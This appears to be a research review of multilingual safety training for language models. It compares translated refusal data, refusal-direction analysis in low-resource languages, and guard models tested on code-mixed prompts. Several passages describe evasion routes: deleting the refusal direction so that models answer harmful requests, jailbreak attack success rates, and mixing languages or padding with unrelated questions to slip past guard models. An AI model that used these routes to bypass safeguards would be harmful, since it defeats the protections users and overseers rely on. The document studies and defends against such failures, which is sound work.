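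The researchers also put localised requests inside jailbreaks. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 24.6% to 0.5% for Llama and from 22.3% to 1.0% for Olmo. Over-refusal of harmless requests inside similar jailbreaks rose slightly for Llama, from 8.2% to 10.3%, but more than doubled for Olmo, from 10.0% to 21.3%. The training data included 56,258 harmful prompts in jailbreaks, so this test measures protection against a kind of attack the models were trained on.

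### What else could explain the improvement

MSafeTemp adds much more than translation. Its prompts include new fillings, paraphrases and harmless counterparts, its responses are newly written, and its training adds a DPO stage after SFT. Neuwinger and colleagues report no training runs that used plain translations of the seed prompts, or the English safety data alone. The improvement can therefore only be attributed to the whole recipe, and the results don't show how much a simpler translated dataset would improve refusal.

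Llama's attack success rate in English fell from 9.9% to 0.2%, so some of its improvement was general, and English data alone might have produced it. Olmo's rate in English was only 1.3% before training, compared with an average of 21.5% over all the languages, so almost all of its improvement came from refusing requests in other languages that it already refused in English. Translation probably contributed to that, although more English training might also have strengthened refusal in other languages.

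Another possibility is that further training of any kind changes how often a model refuses. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* using data unrelated to safety. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples, translated them into eight languages with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and trained a separate copy of each model on each language. They used a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

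They then tested the models on 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, using translations that native speakers had corrected. The table shows some results for the smallest models, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Language of the harmless data | Harmful requests answered in that language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 13.2% → 25.8% |
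| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 42.3% → 4.8% |

The improvement in the last row came from training on data that contained no safety examples. Training probably made the model refuse more by damaging it, because Qwen3-0.6B also became less willing to carry out harmless English requests. The results also depended on the training settings. With a gentler setting, Llama's rate in Hindi rose from 23.0% to 25.3% instead of falling.

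These models are much smaller than those trained on MSafeTemp, but Hawkins and colleagues also ran a shorter experiment with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. After training on harmless data in either English or Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became more willing to answer harmful English requests, while the Qwen models became less willing. The harmless part of the MSafeTemp mix is therefore unlikely to have caused Llama's improvement, since harmless data had the opposite effect on the same model, at least in English. Because the effect's direction varied between models, the Llama result is weak evidence about Olmo or Apertus.

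In the MSafeTemp mix, harmful prompts supplied only 10.5% of the training signal, harmless prompts supplied 16%, and general instructions supplied the rest. A developer could isolate the effect of the refusals by training a second copy of the model on the same mix without the harmful prompts. A third copy, trained with the harmful prompts in English only, would show what translating them adds. All three copies would need the same amount of training and the same tests of over-refusal.

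### English data against several languages

The closest published comparison is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), which introduced RefusEU, a DPO dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages. A model wrote the prompts directly in each language instead of translating them.

The researchers started from two sizes of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove refusals. Refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal activity. Developers find that direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts, then delete it. Starting from such a model makes it easier to see what it learns from the new data, although restoring deleted refusals may be easier than teaching a model to refuse for the first time.

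| Training data | Attack success, 8B model | Attack success, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 67.9% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| The 11 languages other than English | 2.1% | 2.0% |

The 70B model clearly benefited from training on all 12 languages rather than English alone. After English-only training, it answered 19.8% of the harmful prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all 12 languages gave both models their lowest rates of answering harmful prompts, but their averages show that the 8B model did slightly better with English alone.

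The 12-language set was also 12 times as large as the English one, so the 70B model's advantage could come partly from the extra data. For the 8B model, the researchers removed this difference by training a separate copy on 2,889 examples in each language. On Latvian prompts, the English-trained copy had an attack success rate of 6.2%, and the Latvian-trained copy had 8.1%. The English-trained copy also did better than the copy trained on the test language in seven of the 11 other languages. The exceptions were German, French, Czech and Slovenian.

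At this size, English examples often worked at least as well as the same number of examples in the target language. Copies trained on Latvian or Lithuanian also transferred poorly to other languages. The Latvian copy still answered 35% of the harmful prompts in English.

A model with a low attack success rate should also answer harmless prompts, but RefusEU contains none. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested general knowledge and fluency but did not measure over-refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public Llama model trained on RefusEU, it gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of MultiJail's non-English prompts, even in languages far from any in its training data. That result alone doesn't show whether the model is very safe or refuses almost everything.

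### Translated data in latent adversarial training

*MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used translated data and included an English-only comparison. Its method is latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training trains a model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In the latent version, an optimiser instead looks for small changes to the model's internal activity that make a given harmful answer more likely. Each training step then adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses despite those changes. This is meant to protect against attacks that nobody has written yet.

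This training can damage a model's general abilities, so the researchers followed it with SFT on ordinary conversations. They used Google Translate for the harmful prompts and their two kinds of response, but for the much larger set of 15,000 conversations they could only afford SeamlessM4T, a free translation model from Meta that often produced nonsense in the low- and medium-resource languages.

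Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, was trained on six languages, one after another, and three other languages were held out. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench requests, in percent.

| Test language | Original model | English attacks, English chat | Translated attacks, translated chat | Translated attacks, English chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
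| Spanish | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Korean | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 4.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Swahili | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Amharic | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Mandarin (held out) | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Greek (held out) | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Vietnamese (held out) | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Average | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Translating the attack data helped, but translating the conversations as well seems to have reduced the gain. In the table, the version with English conversations cut attack success by 75% averaged over all nine languages, while the fully translated version cut it by 53%. Dunca and colleagues report an average cut of 75% in the trained languages for both versions, which the table doesn't support. They think the nonsensical translations caused the smaller reduction. This is plausible, but they didn't test better translations of the same conversations.

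The evidence has two other weaknesses. The model trained on six languages had six rounds of training and the English-only model had one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language from the effect of more training. Each rate is based on 100 prompts, so the rise in English from 4.7% to 7.0% is a difference of only two or three prompts.

The Swahili and Amharic results are close to meaningless because the original model was already at 0.5% or below, SeamlessM4T had also translated the test prompts, and the classifier that judged the replies was inaccurate in both languages. The study therefore offers no real evidence about the languages where translated data is most needed.

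### Does the response have to be translated too?

The damage from badly translated conversations raises the question of whether the target language needs to appear in the responses at all. Al Sahili compared the options in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. The data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning in each example refers to a safety policy.

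Al Sahili trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on three versions of this data and tested them in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that got a safe reply.

| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English prompts and reasoning | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
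| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement over English-only data came from translating the prompts, although Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of translating the reasoning. Translating the prompts added 14.5 points on one test and 7.8 on the other, while translating the reasoning added 2.1 and 1.0. Al Sahili gives no margins of error, and the gains from translating the reasoning are small enough that they could easily be noise. The paper also doesn't report over-refusal or whether the three copies of the model trained on the same number of examples. No outside reviewers have checked the work, which covers one very small model and relies on an automated judge.

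The self-distillation method of Qin and colleagues needs no written responses because a teacher copy of the model trains a student copy. The teacher sees the English prompt in addition to what the student sees. The prompts came from XSafety in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered those languages and six others.

Training gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing. If y* is the teacher's most probable next token, the weight before normalisation is

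weight = (1 − H / log K) × (1 − p(y*)),

where H is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) over the teacher's K most probable tokens and p(y*) is the probability the student gives to y*. With K set to 32, the weight is highest where the teacher is sure and the student disagrees, as might happen at the first word of a refusal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this weighting lowered attack success on MultiJail from 3.3% to 2.0%.

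The table below compares the method with training on GPT-4o responses. The first two columns give attack success on MultiJail, averaged over ten languages. The third gives accuracy on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, attack success | Qwen-3-8B, attack success | Llama-3-8B, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| SFT on written responses | 8.5% | 17.1% | 17.7% |
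| DPO on written responses | 8.4% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Self-distillation, student writes the replies | 2.0% | 10.0% | 48.2% |

Self-distillation did best in every column, and it also worked in languages outside the training data. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. But the SFT model is a poor baseline because something in its training had badly damaged it. It scored 17.7% on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%. The comparison with DPO is fairer, though DPO also lowered Llama's general knowledge score by nearly seven points.

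These attack success rates aren't comparable with those of Neuwinger and colleagues, because Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as successful attacks. This raises the rate most for Qwen-3-8B in Swahili. In the version where the teacher writes the replies, the model's attack success rate fell from 94.9% to 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid replies and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. The model had learned to recognise the harm but could not express the refusal in Swahili. As with the BlueDot project, the main results don't include over-refusal.

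In one variant, the researchers showed the teacher a correct refusal instead of the English prompt and the instruction to reason in English. Attacks on Llama then succeeded 11.6% of the time, and its general knowledge score fell to 18.6%. The researchers suspect that the student learned a shortcut from the refusals rather than the judgment behind them. If so, translating many refusals could be a poor use of money for a model that already refuses well in English.

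The responses still need to include the target language. In self-distillation, the student practises writing in that language using text the model itself generates. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model only on English, without that practice, it replied in the language of the prompt far less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Many of the refusals behind its low attack success rate are therefore in English, and these count as safe but may be useless to the person who asked.

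The 70B model replied in the user's language almost every time, even after English-only training. A developer with a larger model may therefore be able to add some English refusals to the training data and still get replies in the user's language.

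## How much text in a language does a model need before it refuses in that language?

No study has found a fixed amount. A model first needs enough ordinary text in a language, mostly from pretraining, to represent what a prompt means. If it has learned very little of the language, the internal signal behind its English refusals may barely respond to harmful prompts in that language. Once the model can represent the meaning, a little safety data may be enough. In one experiment, 64 example prompts per language raised refusal of harmful requests in six low-resource languages from 44% to 67% without retraining.

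The choice of method depends on how much text the model needs. Word swapping shows the model scattered words of a language, while translation shows it whole sentences. In the earlier budget for 20 languages, the smallest mixed dataset contained about 5,000 replaced words per language, compared with 330,000 words of prompts in the translated one. If a model already understands Swahili and only has to learn to refuse requests it recognises as harmful, 5,000 words might be plenty. If it can't understand a Swahili request, scattered nouns are unlikely to teach it to, and a few thousand translated prompts may not either.

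### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents each token in a prompt as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A direction is a list of numbers of the same length, and researchers can measure how strongly the activations point along it. Developers had deleted one such direction, the refusal direction, from the Llama models in the RefusEU experiment. Arditi and colleagues, working in English, found in 2024 that removing this direction makes a model answer harmful requests and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

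Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether other languages use the same direction. They put English prompts through Google Translate to get versions in 13 other languages. For each language they studied, they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through a model and computed

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

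The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as the language. The researchers computed r at every layer and at several token positions after the prompt, then kept the version whose removal reduced refusal most on a separate set of prompts.

To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, giving u, and replaced every activation x with

x − (u · x)u.

In two dimensions, if u is (1, 0) and x is (3, 1), the result is (0, 1). The part of x along u is gone and the rest is unchanged. The researchers added a multiple of r to the activations at one layer to make the model refuse more.

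Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful prompts in every language tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising the share of harmful prompts answered to around 90% or more. Miao, Qiu and colleagues also found a shared mechanism using a different method in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026). They traced the connections between neurons that support refusal in each language, then neutralised only those that a language shared with English. Attack success on Qwen3-8B rose from 32.5% to 91.7%, while neutralising the same number of random connections left it at 32.3%.

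But a shared mechanism doesn't help if prompts in a language fail to trigger it. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups are tighter and further apart. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German.

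Their own figures also count against this explanation. Yoruba had a higher separation score (0.32) than German, although Llama refused almost everything in German and very little in Yoruba. So poor separation, at least as this score measures it, can't be the main reason for the failures in Yoruba.

### Languages with much less text

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, and Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) covers the African languages Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote versions adapted to local culture.

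The researchers computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference in each language and measured how much of the English direction it contained. If r is the English difference and s is the difference in the other language, the share retained is

(r · s) / (r · r) × 100%.

The share would be 100% if s were identical to r, and 0% if it pointed in an unrelated direction. These are the results for the literal translations at layer 16:

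| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Of the twelve results, all but Swahili in Llama are below 10%, and half are negative. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar figures, so cultural references don't explain the weak signal.

These results are correlations, because Oppong and colleagues didn't remove or add the direction. They also note that the models' tokenizers break some of these languages, especially Amharic, into many small fragments, which could distort the activations before any safety-related processing. Their estimate that models start a refusal only about 1% of the time relies on a list of standard phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili *samahani*, so it would miss refusals worded differently.

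In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) ran interventions on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia with about 1.1 million native speakers. Tajik is close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added | Language's own direction removed |
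|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 95.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 72.2% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 92.0% |

These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because a confused reply counts as a failure to refuse. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the prompts, but the attack success rate was 16%.

Belarusian behaved much like the languages in the 2025 study, possibly because it is so close to Russian. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already refused few prompts, and removing the English direction made it refuse even fewer. Adding it produced many more refusals but still left over 40% of the harmful prompts unrefused. The directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did not work, and removing the Bashkir one even made the model refuse more Bashkir prompts.

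Ivanova concludes that these two directions don't reliably control refusal in any language, but that is too strong for the Tajik direction. Removing it raised the share of prompts the model didn't refuse from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian, so it evidently contains part of the shared signal.

The method may also be at fault. The 2025 procedure, which Ivanova followed, discards harmful prompts that the model shows little tendency to refuse. If the model refuses only about one in ten harmful prompts in a language, few may remain for computing a direction.

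### Do these findings conflict?

The removal experiments and the study by Oppong and colleagues mostly address different questions. The removal experiments test whether the refusals a model produces depend on the English direction, while Oppong and colleagues measured whether harmful prompts in another language activate that direction. Both results can hold for the same model and language. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, much as in the results for African languages, but removing the English direction still eliminated most of the few refusals in Bashkir.

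A measurement at one fixed layer could also miss a signal that appears earlier or later. Ivanova took directions from layer 30, but the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. The figures for the African languages come from layer 16, which may have lowered some of them.

Models seem to have one main mechanism for refusing, which they use in every language they refuse in. But calling it "universal" is too broad, because how reliably a prompt triggers it varies with the language and the model. In languages the model has seen little of, prompts may almost never trigger it.

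### Recognising harm without refusing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* suggests that models often represent the harm in a prompt written in a low-resource language but don't act on it. The researchers tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with more than 1% of the text, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1%.

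However, the amount of web text in a language is only a rough guide to how often a model will refuse in it. In Swahili, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of the harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 38.6% and Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9%. Llama also refused less often in Japanese, which has plenty of web text, than in Hebrew, which has much less.

To test whether the model distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, the researchers computed a single activation direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range where the model refuses.

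This is harder to reconcile with the African results. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili on Llama and Qwen2.5 models of similar size. If harmful and harmless Swahili prompts barely differ along the refusal direction, a score along that direction shouldn't separate them well. The choice of layer can't easily explain the disagreement for Qwen2.5, because one study used layer 15 and the other layer 16.

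The prompts may explain more of the disagreement between the two studies. The action-failure study used blunt harmful requests and ordinary harmless instructions, which differ in obvious ways, while Oppong and colleagues used Do-Not-Answer, which includes less blatant questions. In the action-failure study's own tests on Indonesian languages, its score worked worst on prompts about privacy, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. The studies also used different sets of languages to compute the direction. Settling the matter would require running both measurements on the same prompts.

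### What 64 examples can do

The action-failure researchers then built a fix that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier uses the model's activations to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. The system adds the refusal direction for prompts labeled harmful and removes it for the rest. The researchers trained the classifier on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of the ten high-resource languages. One version used no examples in the target language, and another added 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones.

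The table gives selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

| Model | No intervention | No target-language examples | 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma achieved most of their gain without any text in the target language. Llama got worse without it, probably because the classifier misclassified many low-scoring harmful prompts as harmless, and the system then removed the direction that might have led Llama to refuse them. With the 64 target-language examples, Llama did better than the original model in all six languages.

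Averaged over the three models, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2% with the 64 examples, and refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. If a prompt has about 12 words, the examples total fewer than 800 words. However, they were used to adjust a classifier that had already been trained on 4,000 prompts in other languages. Fine-tuning a model on 64 prompts might do much less.

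Many harmful prompts still got through, and the reasons differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of them, so a better classifier could catch them. In Qwen, the classifier had caught 68% of them, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added. This was clearest in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32%, so recognising the harm is evidently not enough in a language like this.

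### English data with and without other languages

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights associated with the English refusal connections, less than 1% of the model, using either English safety data alone or the same data plus translations into other languages. The table shows average attack success rates on MultiJail and on AdvBench-x, a translated set of plainly harmful requests.

| Model and test | Before training | English only | English plus translations |
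|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

The two "before" figures for Qwen3-8B in the last row are probably swapped, since elsewhere in the paper the model's attack success rate is about twice as high on MultiJail as on AdvBench-x. As printed, the row seems to show that English data made the model less safe. With the figures exchanged, English-only training barely changed the MultiJail rate, from 22.8% to 23.4%, while adding the translations cut it to 8.3%.

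The effect of training on English data carried over to other languages well in Gemma but unreliably in Qwen. Adding translations helped both models, but it also made the training set larger, which could account for part of the gain. The translations weren't sufficient on their own. After the researchers fine-tuned all of Qwen3-8B's weights, apparently on the same multilingual data, its MultiJail rate was still 24.5% in a slightly different set of languages.

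Safety training data doesn't always have to include a language for the model to refuse in it. The researchers trained Gemma five times, each time leaving out one of Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali and testing on it. Average attack success in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail, consistent with the improvement Neuwinger and colleagues found in languages outside MSafeTemp's training data. In Bengali it fell from 13.0% to 7.3%, still the highest of the five. But Gemma also gained the most from training on English alone, so this is weak evidence about Qwen.

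Miao and colleagues explain the pattern with an approximation. Write g_E for the gradient of the English safety loss and g_T for that of the target language, counting only the weights that support refusal in both. A gradient describes how the loss responds to small changes in each weight. For a small training step of size η, with weight α on the target-language data,

change in target-language loss ≈ −η (g_T · g_E + α g_T · g_T).

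The first term is the help from English data, which depends on whether training on the two languages changes the weights in similar ways. The second is the help from data in the target language, which can't be negative. The researchers found that refusal-related activity generally resembled the activity in English more closely for languages with more pretraining text. Refusal in languages with less, such as Nepali, may therefore depend more on examples in those languages.

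### Predictions for word swapping and translation

None of these studies trained a model on mixed prompts, so the predictions below are inferences.

The same approximation applies to word swapping. If mixed prompts with gradient g_M replace the translated ones, the second term becomes α g_T · g_M. Its value depends on how closely a mixed prompt resembles one written entirely in the target language. If only two of a prompt's eleven words are in Spanish, g_M is probably close to g_E, so the example does little more than an extra English one would. Swapping a larger share of the words should help, especially if they convey the harmful meaning. Full translation provides the full benefit only if it is accurate.

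The action-failure results suggest another disadvantage of swapping. In a low-resource language, the harmful prompts that a model answers tend to have weak harmfulness scores. A mixed prompt still contains English, which probably raises its score, so the model would train on prompts it already recognises easily. Fully translated prompts would include the weak-scoring ones it needs. The harmless half of the data matters too, because the model has to learn where the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts lies in that language.

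| How the model handles the language now | Likely effect of word swapping | Likely effect of full translation |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses most harmful prompts, like Llama-3.1-8B in German | Small, since little is left to fix | Small, for the same reason |
| Separates harmful from harmless prompts but often answers both, like Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili | Some improvement, mainly when harmful words change language | Larger improvement, perhaps from a modest number of prompts |
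| Barely separates them, like Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir | Little, because the model may not know the inserted words | Limited until the model has learned more of the language from ordinary text |

The last row probably covers many of the languages that have a dictionary but no translator. Training on many refusals in such a language could teach the model to refuse any request in that language, as seems to have happened with Olmo in Swahili.

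A developer with access to a model's activations can check which row applies before paying for data. Native speakers would write or correct a few dozen harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and the developer would measure how well a refusal direction from high-resource languages separates the two sets. If it separates them well but the model still answers the harmful prompts, safety data in the language is worth buying. If it barely separates them at several layers, ordinary text in the language is probably the better purchase.

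## Do models trained on translated data also refuse code-mixed prompts?

Guard models trained mostly on translated data recognise most harmful prompts that mix languages, though they usually miss more of these than they do harmful English prompts. The evidence on chat models is weaker because the main tests of mixed prompts compare finished models, not copies of one model trained with and without translations, and because many of the replies they count as safe aren't refusals.

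### A guard model trained mostly on translations

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guard models for 17 languages on 1.91 million examples. About three quarters of these came from WildGuardMix, the English collection that also supplied seeds for MSafeTemp. The researchers used two open translation models to translate it into the other 16 languages, and gave each translation the label of its English original. The remaining 0.43 million examples were real conversations between users and chatbots in many languages. Some of these may mix languages, but the researchers added no artificially mixed prompts.

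They then tested the models on two sets of prompts that exist in both English and code-mixed versions. One is CSRT, which GPT-4o made by merging MultiJail's translations. The other comes from Aegis, an English safety dataset, and also has a fully translated version. The table gives F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and includes two other guard models for comparison.

| Guard model | CSRT, English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
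|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5, 7B) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral, 8B) | 95.2 | 90.0 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5, 0.5B) | 94.4 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |

The two larger PolyGuard models lost five or six points on the mixed CSRT prompts, and the smallest lost ten. On Aegis, all three did better on mixed prompts than on full translations. MD-Judge, whose training data was mainly English, also did far better on the mixed Aegis prompts than on the translations, probably because the mixed prompts keep a lot of English.

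CSRT is the harder test because only about a fifth of its text is English, and four of its ten languages (Vietnamese, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) are missing from PolyGuard's training data. PolyGuard's score near 90 is good evidence that a classifier can handle mixed text without training on artificially mixed examples. MD-Judge's fall to 50 suggests that multilingual data helped, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

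These results don't isolate the effect of the translations, however. Kumar and colleagues also trained versions on the translations alone and on the real conversations alone. On PolyGuard's translated test set, the Qwen 7B version scored 85.0 with translations alone, 64.7 with conversations alone and 83.8 with both. The researchers credit the conversations with making the models more robust, including to code-switched text, but they report only averages for these versions, with no separate score for code-switched text. The conversations could therefore account for part of PolyGuard's success on code-mixed prompts.

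### English mixed with one other language

*MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that mix English with one other language, which is a more ordinary kind of mixing than CSRT's. One of them, "How to 绕过 the bank's 信用审查?", means "How to bypass the bank's credit check?"

MrGuard is a guard model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was trained on about 30,000 English prompts and 6,000 prompts that GPT-4o-mini translated from a sample of the English ones into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. MrGuard writes a short explanation before its verdict. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts on prompts with more and more local slang and references.

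The researchers assumed that every prompt in their MultiJail test was harmful, so a guard model could not raise a false alarm. F1 then depends only on r, the share of prompts that the model flags:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r), which gives r = F1 / (2 − F1).

Converting the published scores in this way gives the share of harmful prompts that each guard model missed. The figures are approximate because the mixed scores are averages over several languages.

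| Guard model | Training data | Explains its verdict | Missed in English | Missed when mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English, 6,000 other | Yes | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English | Yes | 8.9% | 13.2% |
| WildGuard | 87,000 English | No | 9.2% | 30.8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 English | No | 23.5% | 70.5% |

MrGuard's F1 fell from 98.2 to 96.7, which means it missed nearly twice as many harmful prompts. It still did best of the models tested.

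Translated data may not be the main reason a model handles code-mixed prompts well. GuardReasoner was trained only on English and also handled them fairly well, while two other English-only models did much worse. Unlike those two, GuardReasoner explains its verdicts, so learning to reason about a prompt may help more than training on other languages. It also had the most English training data of the four models, which could explain part of its lead.

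Aegis 2.0 and MrGuard used the same English dataset and base model, but MrGuard added translations, explanations and reinforcement learning all at once. Yang and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning and some of its components in separate experiments, but they didn't train a version without the translations.

The test also can't detect over-blocking. A guard model that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score, even though MultiJail includes a question about protecting one's credit card details from criminals. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4o relabel the prompts, so some items in their CSRT test count as safe.

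A guard model that does well on one kind of code-mixing may not do well on another. Yang and colleagues also took harmful questions in several languages and placed each one between unrelated questions in Vietnamese. Llama Guard 3's F1 on MultiJail, averaged over those languages, fell from 77.1 to 8.7, although it had lost less than four points when the languages were mixed within a sentence. MrGuard's fell from 96.5 to 92.4. Unrelated questions in any language could make the harmful one harder to detect, so the change of language may explain only part of the drop.

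### From recognising harm to refusing

PolyGuard and MrGuard are fine-tuned chat models, so their results show that models of this size can learn to recognise harm in code-mixed text. This makes it more plausible that training on translated refusals would also help a chat model with code-mixed prompts, since a model must recognise harmful prompts to refuse only those.

A guard model is trained to look for harm in every input, while a chat model can detect harm and still answer, as the experiments on low-resource languages showed. We therefore can't convert a classifier's F1 score of 90 into a refusal rate for a chat model, even if both started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts.

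The classifier results apply directly if the developer runs the guard model in front of the chat model and blocks whatever it flags. The chat model's own refusals then matter less, but every false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

### How chat models have done on mixed prompts

Yoo and colleagues tested chat models on CSRT in May and June 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. They measured attack success, refusal and comprehension separately. The table gives their results for two of the models, in percent.

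| Model | Measure | English | Javanese | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Attack success | 13.65 | 21.02 | 26.03 |
| GPT-4o | Refusal | 99.18 | 67.00 | 54.18 |
| GPT-4o | Comprehension | 89.05 | 59.33 | 67.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Attack success | 1.27 | 8.89 | 3.18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Refusal | 98.96 | 77.49 | 67.03 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Comprehension | 95.43 | 61.75 | 80.25 |

Code-mixed prompts succeeded against GPT-4o nearly twice as often as English ones, and more often than Javanese ones. They succeeded less often than Javanese prompts against Claude 3 Sonnet, although Claude refused fewer of the code-mixed prompts. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude had already been trained on the English originals, most of which came from a dataset that Anthropic published. If so, its low attack success rates are weak evidence of how it would respond to new prompts.

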